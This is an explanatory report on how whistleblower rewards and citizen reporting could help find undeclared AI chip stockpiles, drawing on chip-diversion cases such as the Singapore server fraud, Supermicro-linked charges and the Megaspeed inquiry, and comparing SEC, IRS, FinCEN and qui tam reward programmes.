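# Whistleblower Rewards and Societal Verification Against Hidden AI Chip Stockpiles

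## Undeclared AI chips and the people who know about them

Whistleblower rewards and societal verification are two ways of finding AI chips that their owners have hidden from the authorities. Both depend on people reporting what they have seen, while most other methods use instruments. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Writers on the subject usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100.

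A whistleblower is a person who reports a violation to an employer, an authority or the public. Many are insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers' staff who learnt of the violation through their work. In a reward programme, a public office takes such reports and pays for those that lead to penalties; the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs one for securities violations. Societal verification is the broader practice of using citizens' reports and observations, in addition to official inspectors, to check compliance with an agreement. Outsiders can contribute too, such as a neighbour who notices that a quiet building is getting a new substation.

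### Why a limit on computing power starts with a declaration

A government that wants to limit AI development can count chips more easily than algorithms or data, which are files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only input with a notable physical footprint. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or a number of chips above which an activity needs monitoring or a licence, or is forbidden. To define which chips count, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows the criteria of US export controls: total performance, performance density, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres.

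Inspectors can't reliably enforce a threshold unless they know how many chips there are in total. If a company shows them 20,000 chips and proves that none took part in a forbidden training run, they have still learnt nothing about another 20,000 in a different town. Counting chips not yet made is manageable, because only a handful of firms make the memory, the packaging and the lithography machines, and an authority could follow each new chip from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most of them to come under control when an agreement begins, through declarations in which owners tell an authority which AI chips they hold and where. A hidden stockpile consists of chips, running or in storage, that should have been declared but were not.

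Koopmanschap and Barten use public records to estimate how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It knew much less about where the chips were, as the large facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

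To check a declared site, an inspector has an address, a number of chips and perhaps a list of chip identities. The inspector can count the machines, install cameras and compare the site's power draw with what that many chips should use. As a last resort, someone can switch the site off. An owner's claim to have no other chips gives inspectors no address to visit, and the number of places to search rises quickly as the sites of interest get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (MW) and 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 MW; millions of ordinary commercial premises have loads of about 0.1 MW. They conclude that as an agreement's threshold falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part to fail. If that happens, inspectors will be monitoring only the sites that owners chose to declare.

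### Which duties exist, and which are proposals

As of early December 2026, no treaty obliges anyone to declare AI chips, and the United States keeps no general register of who owns them. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was a step towards one. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the location and computing power of very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

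Export control is the nearest working regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, requires a licence before the most capable chips go to certain countries. Moving chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid is called diversion, and people already go to prison for it. Licences can carry reporting conditions, but the regime governs movement, so a company that buys H100s in Ohio and keeps them there does not have to report them to BIS.

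Congress may add to this. The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, according to the March 2026 committee text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Either periodic audits at the approved destination or signals that reveal a chip's location would meet the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that "periodic" need not mean unannounced. An announced audit shows only how a site looks that day, but staff would also know how it looked the week before. The bill is one of three that lawmakers want in the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the Senate Banking chair's support on 3 December, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to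 China*, described Scott's approval as the last the measures needed to go into the package. None of the three is law yet, and the Chip Security Act would not make American owners declare the chips they hold at home.

A real chip register is still only a proposal. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which owners would record each chip and its location with a regulator and update the entry at every sale. They think a government could set it up in under a year. Seven of the eight verification and treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of register.

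Undeclared chips may therefore have been bought legally. If a future law required firms to declare their chips, a firm that had lawfully bought 5,000 two years before the law and reported only 4,000 would have a hidden stockpile of 1,000 without having smuggled any. Its invoices and delivery notes would all be genuine, and only its declaration would be false. A smuggler's paperwork may be wrong from the first shipment, which gives a freight clerk a chance to notice. Evidence about how people discover diversion is the best available guide to how they might discover hidden stockpiles, but it comes from cases that involve more false paperwork.

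### Four claims to check and six layers of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the whole task into claims that a verifier must confirm. Their scope is large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Owners declare both the large clusters they have and what they use them for, and the verifier then has four subgoals:

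- **1.A:** the declared uses are accurate, so that a model really came from the training run its developer described.
- **1.B:** the declared uses obey the rules.
- **2.A:** declared clusters are not also doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- **2.B:** no undeclared clusters exist, whether inside known data centres or standing alone.

If all four claims hold, the only possible large-scale violation is one made up of small violations across the categories. A violator needs to defeat only one subgoal and will pick the one with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that lowest figure. As a hypothetical example, if a regime catches 95 per cent of violations under 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but 30 per cent under 2.B, which covers hidden stockpiles, its overall chance of detection is about 30 per cent.

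Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle meet all four subgoals. One uses security features inside the chip to sign a record of what it ran. Another uses network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. A third uses sensors, such as power meters, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff (who may reveal a violation unintentionally), and the work of national intelligence agencies.

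The technical layers are weakest on 2.B, because nobody can fit a tap or a meter to a cluster they have not found. Baker and colleagues propose to fill this gap with chips or servers that block forbidden work, and with a chain of custody, in which inspectors trace random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Tamper-proofing is an unsolved engineering problem, and they concede that chips already in circulation would challenge the chain of custody. They class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined violator could evade them.

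2.B therefore relies on people more than any other part of the scheme does. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple, precedented and ready to use, but their effectiveness as unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. They also note that evading the other checks usually requires more people. For example, an owner who uses unusual construction to avoid satellite detection has to hire someone to build it.

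### What power and heat can reveal

A hundred thousand H100s in operation draw about 130 MW by Scher and Thiergart's figures, or 1.3 kW per chip including its share of the server. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. It comes from a single open-source classifier, which caught every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding facilities, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder for everyone.

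Below that size, the signal is hard to tell from the background. Five thousand H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart warn that twenty such sites might train a model together, at an extra cost a state could well afford. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same cautious assumption and conclude that controls must cover small data centres too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would go further and monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect a satellite to detect reliably.

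Chips in storage draw almost no power, need no cooling and give off no heat, so power meters and infrared cameras cannot detect them. Because these instruments measure activity, they cannot show whether a declaration of chips held omits an idle stockpile.

Keeping chips idle is expensive. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, and newer models overtake them while they sit unused. The expense is a real deterrent for a company, but less so for a state that wants a reserve. Idle chips are harmless until someone plugs them in, perhaps in several small batches, and a forbidden training run may be well under way by the time a meter registers the load. A person who saw the delivery could have reported it months earlier.

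Scher and colleagues argue in their draft that states will sign a strict agreement only when concern about AI is widespread, and that whistleblowers are likely under those conditions. This argument has some merit, but it concerns the population at large, and an owner hiding chips can choose staff who are unlikely to report them. The number of people who work on AI is a better reason for hope. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But these people build models, and storing crated chips requires none of them. Baker and colleagues also note that AI may take over much of their work, while people continue to build and maintain the data centres. The number of potential witnesses to a hidden stockpile therefore depends on how many people handle the hardware or the money.

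### Who meets the chips between factory and rack

The draft agreement names data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people worth interviewing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add contractors and local residents. People in each job see a different part of the supply chain.

| Stage | Who is there | What they could truthfully report | What they probably do not know |
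|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Account managers at chip and server makers, distributors, resellers | Buyer, model, quantity, delivery date; a buyer who would not explain the order | Where the chips went after the first delivery |
| Freight and storage | Forwarders, drivers, warehouse staff | Delivery address, number and weight of crates; goods still packed after months | What the crates hold, beyond the label |
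| Customs | Brokers, customs officers | Stated contents, value and recipient; papers that do not match the goods | The final user, and anything that never crossed a border |
| Installation | Rack and cabling technicians, field engineers | Address, number of racks, serial numbers of the servers they handled | Who owns the chips, if a subcontractor hired them |
| Electrical and cooling work | Electricians, cooling technicians, utility planners | Capacity ordered and installed; a load out of keeping with the building's stated purpose | The model and number of chips |
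| Operations | Data-centre technicians, system administrators, security guards | How many machines are running and for whom; machines missing from the inventory | Chips the owner keeps elsewhere |
| Finance | Accountants, auditors, lenders, insurers | Invoices, loans secured on chips, insured value at an address | Whether the chips are where the books put them |

A stockpile that nobody has switched on has few witnesses in installation, electrical work or operations. The remaining witnesses, in sales, freight, customs and finance, are a smaller group who mostly work for other companies and may have dealt with the chips for only one afternoon. A running cluster has more witnesses, and they return every day. Insider reports are therefore less likely to reveal chips in storage than chips in use. Power meters have a greater weakness here because they can't detect chips that are switched off,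 while the people who sold or paid for the chips could still report them.

Few of the people in the table know what the owner declared. A cabling technician can say that forty racks went into a particular building in March, but cannot tell whether this was a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, which would help staff but not a haulier. The authority holds every declaration and can look up the building. So a useful report may contain only an address, a date and a rough count, and may come from someone who never suspected anything.

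## How diverted AI chips have been discovered so far

No duty to declare chips is in force yet, so the known cases all concern diversion. Enough is public about four of them to examine who noticed first, what evidence they had, how long detection took and how many chips had moved by then. Most of the accusations are still unproved.

### An anonymous tip in Singapore

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) announced that three men would be charged in court on 27 February.

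Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters on 3 March that the case began with an anonymous tip and that no government had asked the authorities to act (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). According to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, the tip was about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia, possibly on the way to an unknown destination. A freight clerk or a rival dealer could have known that much, and the public cannot tell what kind of person sent the tip.

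The police acted quickly once the tip arrived. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the start of the inquiry to February 2025, so the raids followed within four weeks. But according to The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025), one man was charged with deceiving a server supplier about the end user in 2023, and the other two with doing so in 2024. The earliest alleged deception was 14 to 26 months old when the police raids took place.

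In March prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Shanmugam had no figure for the number of servers, but we can roughly estimate the number of chips from the price of another order. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, mentions a smuggler who handled servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, $390 million would buy about 7,800 chips.

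Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors charged the men with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers, Dell and Supermicro. To prove this, prosecutors must show where the servers ended up. The tip gave police a starting point, but Shanmugam said his officers could not trace the servers beyond Singapore's border, and he asked Malaysia and the United States for records.

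Sales staff and forwarders were handling the orders for more than a year before this report, and a reward could have prompted it sooner. But Shanmugam did not mention any payment to the informant, who may well have reported for other reasons.

### A Huawei processor taken apart

The second discovery came from inspecting hardware and needed no witness. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that dismantles electronics to study them, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. US rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei. In October 2024 TSMC said it had alerted the US government to a possible violation, and by April 2025 Reuters had reported that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. In June 2025 CNAS, which cites both reports, described TSMC as under investigation.

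A die examined in a laboratory is hard to dispute as evidence, but analysts can get one only after it has been made, built into a product and sold. They also can't learn much from one processor about how many more there are. People at the company that placed the order would have known the quantity, and some of them presumably knew the real customer. They could have reported it before the first wafer left the factory.

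This method would be of little use against a hidden stockpile, because the owner has no reason to sell any of it.

### A compliance team and the Supermicro-linked servers

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men connected with the server maker Supermicro: a co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice alleges that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $50,000 a chip, that is about 10,000 chips.

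These allegations have not been proven in court. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that the co-founder pleaded not guilty on 1 April. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive has said that the accused deceived the company too.

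If prosecutors are right, Supermicro employees were the first to notice signs of diversion. According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the export compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Two of the accused allegedly got the holds lifted, steered the audits and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The leases suggest the compliance team was worried that Company-1 was ordering more servers than it seemed able to house. An outsider could not easily have compared the company's orders with its data-centre space.

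Prosecutors say that when the company inspected a warehouse in August 2025, it saw non-working replicas, and that the accused prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. An inspector who only counts servers at a declared address can therefore miss a diversion, because replicas can make the count correct.

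However, the alleged deception took a lot of labour. People had to build thousands of replicas and move them into place, and workers at a logistics company repacked the real servers in unmarked boxes. This seems to support Baker and colleagues' point that evasion brings in more accomplices. Any of these workers could have described what they did, though some may not have understood its purpose.

The compliance staff were even better placed to alert the government. If any of the holds came before late April 2025, an employee who went to BIS after a superior lifted the hold could have given the agency a chance to stop the $510 million of servers. Instead, the charges came about two years after the first sales. The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation but does not say what prompted it, so an informant may have played an undisclosed part.

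### Megaspeed, under suspicion since 2024

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in about two years. US authorities suspect the company of diverting some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

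The American dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), and the Singaporean ones from the Ministry of Home Affairs.

- 2024: The Commerce Department's own monitoring turns up suspicious activity, and it opens an investigation.
- February 2025: Singapore's police and customs start a separate inquiry into several companies, Megaspeed among them, over possible false declarations.
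- May 2025: Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On the 24th BIS agents carry out a check at the company and interview its chief executive.
- November 2025: Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia.
- February 2026: Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that the former chief executive committed an offence over the declarations. Their inquiry into the company and six other people continues.
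- 16 November 2026: The two US departments confirm that a criminal investigation is under way, led by the Justice Department.
- 23 November 2026: The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding, from Malaysian trade records, that Megaspeed imported about $787 million worth of Nvidia chips in November 2025. Nvidia says its block on sales has held since June 2025, apart from parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department allowed. The records suggest that one seller's refusal was not enough to cut off the supply, but they do not prove diversion, since the chips may have stayed in Malaysia.

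Bloomberg also checked what Nvidia had told the government. Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 short. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. Data-centre operators know whose machines they house, so a reporter was able to check Nvidia's account by asking them.

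Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports no public charges as of 1 December 2026. BIS justified the blacklisting in a filing by citing a "significant risk" that the listed firms were or might become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than a conviction requires (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

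Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, as saying afterwards that Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Meeks was describing a closed session, and the remark he attributes to Huang does not identify Megaspeed as the route.

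An insider's report would have done less to raise the first suspicion here than in Singapore, because officials were already suspicious in 2024. They lacked evidence of where the servers were, and a technician or a landlord could have supplied some of it. Which government received the report would also have mattered. Singapore says it learnt of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check. By then, both governments had been investigating the company for about four months, and at least one did not know about the other's investigation.

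### What BIS did with its leads

The value of a tip depends on what the agency that receives it does with it, and BIS's handling of chip cases in 2025 is disputed. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that the Megaspeed inquiry stopped suddenly after months of work. Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS, and the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and the sequence alone does not show that the lawyer's contact caused the halt. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

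CBS News has since reported that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI, according to passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official told CBS. Before Megaspeed, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to CBS reporting cited in Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026).

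The two departments defend their record by citing 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. They also say that penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Both accounts could be true, because prosecutors may bring several large cases while many smaller inquiries stall. But the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and had produced no public charge by December 2026, and it is not clear that an earlier tip would have shortened this delay.

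BIS is also short of money. As of June 2025, CNAS put its total budget at $191 million and found that its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the chip rules had added far more to enforce. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64 per cent. CNAS also recommended a reward programme and argued that it would pay for itself, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. That assumes BIS has the staff to turn reports into penalties, and more reports would add to the same investigators' work before any penalties were paid.

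### How many chips smugglers may have moved

CNAS estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges to produce a range of results. In the model, some chips move through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and send them on, and others through real cloud companies that serve as fronts, buying large volumes directly and passing on a share. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on known cases where it could, and calls the result an extrapolation with much uncertainty in both directions.

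Two cruder estimates are of the same order of magnitude. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers can advertise chips they do not have. The founder of a Chinese start-up also guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

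The agreement between the three figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The model estimates a year's flow, while the other two figures measure a stock at one moment. Some of the model's inputs came from press reports that also relied on people in the trade, who may repeat one another's numbers.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. The Supermicro allegations, made nine months after the estimate, are a reason to doubt the low end of that range. If the allegations are true, a single scheme moved as many chips in three weeks of 2025 as the low estimate for all smugglers in all of 2024.

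### Sources of discovery

Journalists have also uncovered chip diversion. CNAS counts six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, partly by interviewing sellers, who were often quite willing to talk. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) is a more recent report based on records. The table lists these findings with the four cases, and the amounts in it are allegations by prosecutors or reporters.

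| What brought it to light | Case | Delay | Amount | Insiders who might have reported earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | Singapore server sales | 14 to 26 months from the earliest alleged lie to the arrests | $390 million of transactions | Suppliers' sales staff, forwarders |
| Dismantling a product | TSMC dies in a Huawei processor | Until the finished processor could be bought | Not measurable from one processor | Staff of the company that ordered the dies |
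| Compliance team's holds and audits; what began the FBI case is not public | Supermicro-linked servers | About two years from the first sales to the charges | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it diverted in three weeks | Compliance staff, warehouse workers |
| Official monitoring | Megaspeed | Suspicion in 2024; no public charges by December 2026 | More than $4.8 billion bought; diverted amount, if any, unknown | Data-centre technicians, landlords |
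| Trade records read by reporters | Megaspeed's later imports | About a year from import to publication | 17,544 chips, about $787 million | Customs brokers, resellers |
| Interviews with sellers | Smuggling orders reported in 2024 | Not known | Orders of $120 million and $103 million | Resellers' staff, drivers |

The table cannot show how often each method succeeds, because it omits undiscovered cases. Schemes that were small, ended after one shipment or employed only loyal people are less likely to appear. The table probably also undercounts tips, since prosecutors have good reason to protect informants but no good reason to hide inspections.

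The known cases may leave out most of the diverted chips. Assuming $50,000 per chip, the Singapore transactions and the two orders in the last row total about 12,000 chips, less than a tenth of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. The share would be higher if prosecutors prove the Supermicro-linked sales and some of them took place that year.

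## How securities and tax regulators pay informants

The United States was already paying informants in other fields when CNAS proposed rewards for reports of chip smuggling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each have an office for this. The proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act would set up a reward programme at BIS. The SEC and IRS programmes are the best available guide to how an insider who reports hidden chips might fare.

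### One report's route through the SEC

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC must pay a whistleblower who voluntarily reports original information that leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. For example, an accountant at a listed server maker could qualify by reporting that the company recorded sales to customers that do not exist.

Claimants often fail one of these tests, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the usual reasons. A tip is not voluntary if the accountant submits it after the SEC or certain other authorities have asked them about the subject. Information is original only if it comes from the accountant's own knowledge or analysis. The SEC also denies awards to people who never gave their information to the SEC itself and to people whose tips investigators did not use.

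SEC rules make it harder for compliance and internal-audit staff to qualify for rewards. What they learn in those jobs generally does not count as original information, with exceptions such as when 120 days have passed since they told a senior officer. A similar rule at BIS could have delayed or ruled out a reward for Supermicro's compliance team.

The accountant can file anonymously, but only through a lawyer, who submits the form and passes on the investigators' questions. The SEC must learn the accountant's name before it pays, but the employer need not, though the employer may guess who filed if few people knew about the false sales.

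The investigation that follows is often long. If it ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website and the accountant has 90 days to claim an award. Staff then make a preliminary decision, which the accountant can contest before the Commission issues a final order.

The $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions ordered, but the award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the collected penalty, the part actually paid. If the SEC orders the server maker to pay $15 million and collects $12 million, the accountant can receive between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. If two people qualify, they share a single award within that range.

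In a case of this size the accountant would probably get the full 30 per cent. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed the maximum whenever it does not expect the award to exceed $5 million and has nothing to hold against the claimant. The presumption can fail if the claimant gave little help. In larger cases, or where there is something to hold against the claimant, the SEC weighs several factors:

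- **Raising the share:** how much the information mattered, how much the informant helped afterwards, whether the violation was still going on or partly took place abroad, and whether the informant also used the company's own reporting system.
- **Lowering the share:** unreasonable delay, involvement in the violation, and interference with the company's reporting system.

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference. People who took part in a violation, or profited from it, can therefore still be paid. That would be useful in chip cases, since the people who know most about a hidden stockpile may have helped hide it.

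The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with sanctions paid by violators. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of the year, but an informant receives nothing if the SEC collects no money in their case. In one 2025 case, the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

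### How the tax programme differs

If the accountant had found unpaid tax instead, the report would have gone to the IRS Whistleblower Office. Informants must sign their claims under penalty of perjury, so they cannot claim an award anonymously, according to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The office still received some anonymous claims and sent 152 of them to the department that handles ordinary tips.

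The IRS has a higher threshold than the SEC. More than $2 million must be in dispute, and an individual taxpayer's income must have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years at issue. The minimum share is also higher, with the IRS generally paying 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects. On $12 million the accountant would get at least $1.8 million, compared with $1.2 million from the SEC. The IRS can pay smaller awards at its discretion in cases that miss the threshold. These made up 84 of its 105 awards in fiscal year 2024, but $3 million of the $123.5 million it paid. An informant who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Tax Court.

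The largest difference is the wait, which the IRS warns is generally several years. The IRS pays awards out of the tax it has collected, and it cannot do so while the taxpayer might still get the money back. It must first complete the audit, resolve any appeal or court case, and collect the tax. It then has to wait until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund, generally two years. If several informants contributed to the case, a dispute over one person's share can delay everyone's payment.

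To shorten the wait, the office now splits large claims and pays for each part as it becomes final. These early payments accounted for 89 per cent of the money it paid in 2024. The office also reports that it paid the larger awards within 48 days, on average, after all the legal requirements were met, but that figure leaves out nearly all the time an informant spends waiting.

### Other regulators and private lawsuits

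The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodities and derivatives, runs a programme on much the same terms as the SEC's. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has one for money laundering and sanctions violations. In a qui tam suit, by contrast, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery.

| Route | What it covers | Smallest case | Usual share | Can the informant file anonymously? | When the money comes |
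|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities violations | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30% of the collected penalty | Yes, through a lawyer | After the final award order and collection |
| CFTC | Commodities and derivatives violations | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30% of the collected penalty | Yes, through a lawyer | After the final award order and collection |
| FinCEN, under the rule proposed in 2026 | Money laundering and sanctions violations | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30% of the collected penalty | Yes | After a final Treasury decision and collection |
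| IRS | Unpaid tax and related violations | More than $2 million in dispute | 15–30% of the money collected | No | When the taxpayer can no longer appeal or seek a refund |
| Qui tam suit | Fraud against the federal government | None | 15–25% if the government joins, 25–30% if it does not | No, though the court seals the suit at first | After a judgment or settlement |

Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) notes that FinCEN took more than five years after its whistleblower programme was created to propose procedures for it, which it announced on 30 March 2026 and opened to comment until 1 June. Claims would follow steps similar to the SEC's, from a public notice to a final decision, with an appeal inside the Treasury, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement FinCEN’s AML Whistleblower Program*. Only individuals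 could claim, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, so a company that reported a competitor would not qualify for an award.

According to Skadden's *FinCEN Takes Steps to Implement Whistleblower Incentives Program* (2026), FinCEN's proposed rule would not limit awards to US citizens. This matters for AI chips because many witnesses to diversion work in places like Singapore and Malaysia. But the laws it covers, listed in Orrick's *FinCEN proposes rule to implement ‘paid’ whistleblower program* (2026), concern money laundering, sanctions, drug traffickers and trade with enemies. They do not include the Export Control Reform Act, the basis for BIS's chip rules. A driver who reported delivering smuggled chips therefore probably would not qualify for an award, though a bank clerk who reported suspicious payments for them might.

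#### Suing on the government's behalf

Qui tam suits rest on the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly defraud the federal government. *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, describes the procedure. A private person, called a relator, files a complaint, which the court keeps secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government can then take over the case or leave the relator to pursue it alone. A defendant who loses owes three times the damages plus a penalty for each violation.

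This route appeals to anyone worried about the stalled inquiries at BIS, since a relator can go ahead when an agency is short of staff or declines to act. However, the government can still end the suit. On 13 November 2026 a court upheld the government's decision to end a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials that it had at first declined to join. In that ruling, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, Willett (2026) describes the claims as the government's to control even when a private citizen brings them.

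Courts have not fully settled whether the Constitution allows these suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it had inflated its Medicare bills. A district judge threw out the case in 2024, reasoning that relators are in effect officers of the United States, whom the president must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch concluded that a relator does not hold the "continuing position" that makes someone an officer, because a relator serves for a single case, receives at most one payment and cannot hand the role to anyone else.

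Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge, and Mintz's *Zafirov Update* (2026) argues that this agreement makes Supreme Court review less likely. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to the district judge. One is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and the other is that the president has too little control over relators to ensure they apply the law faithfully.

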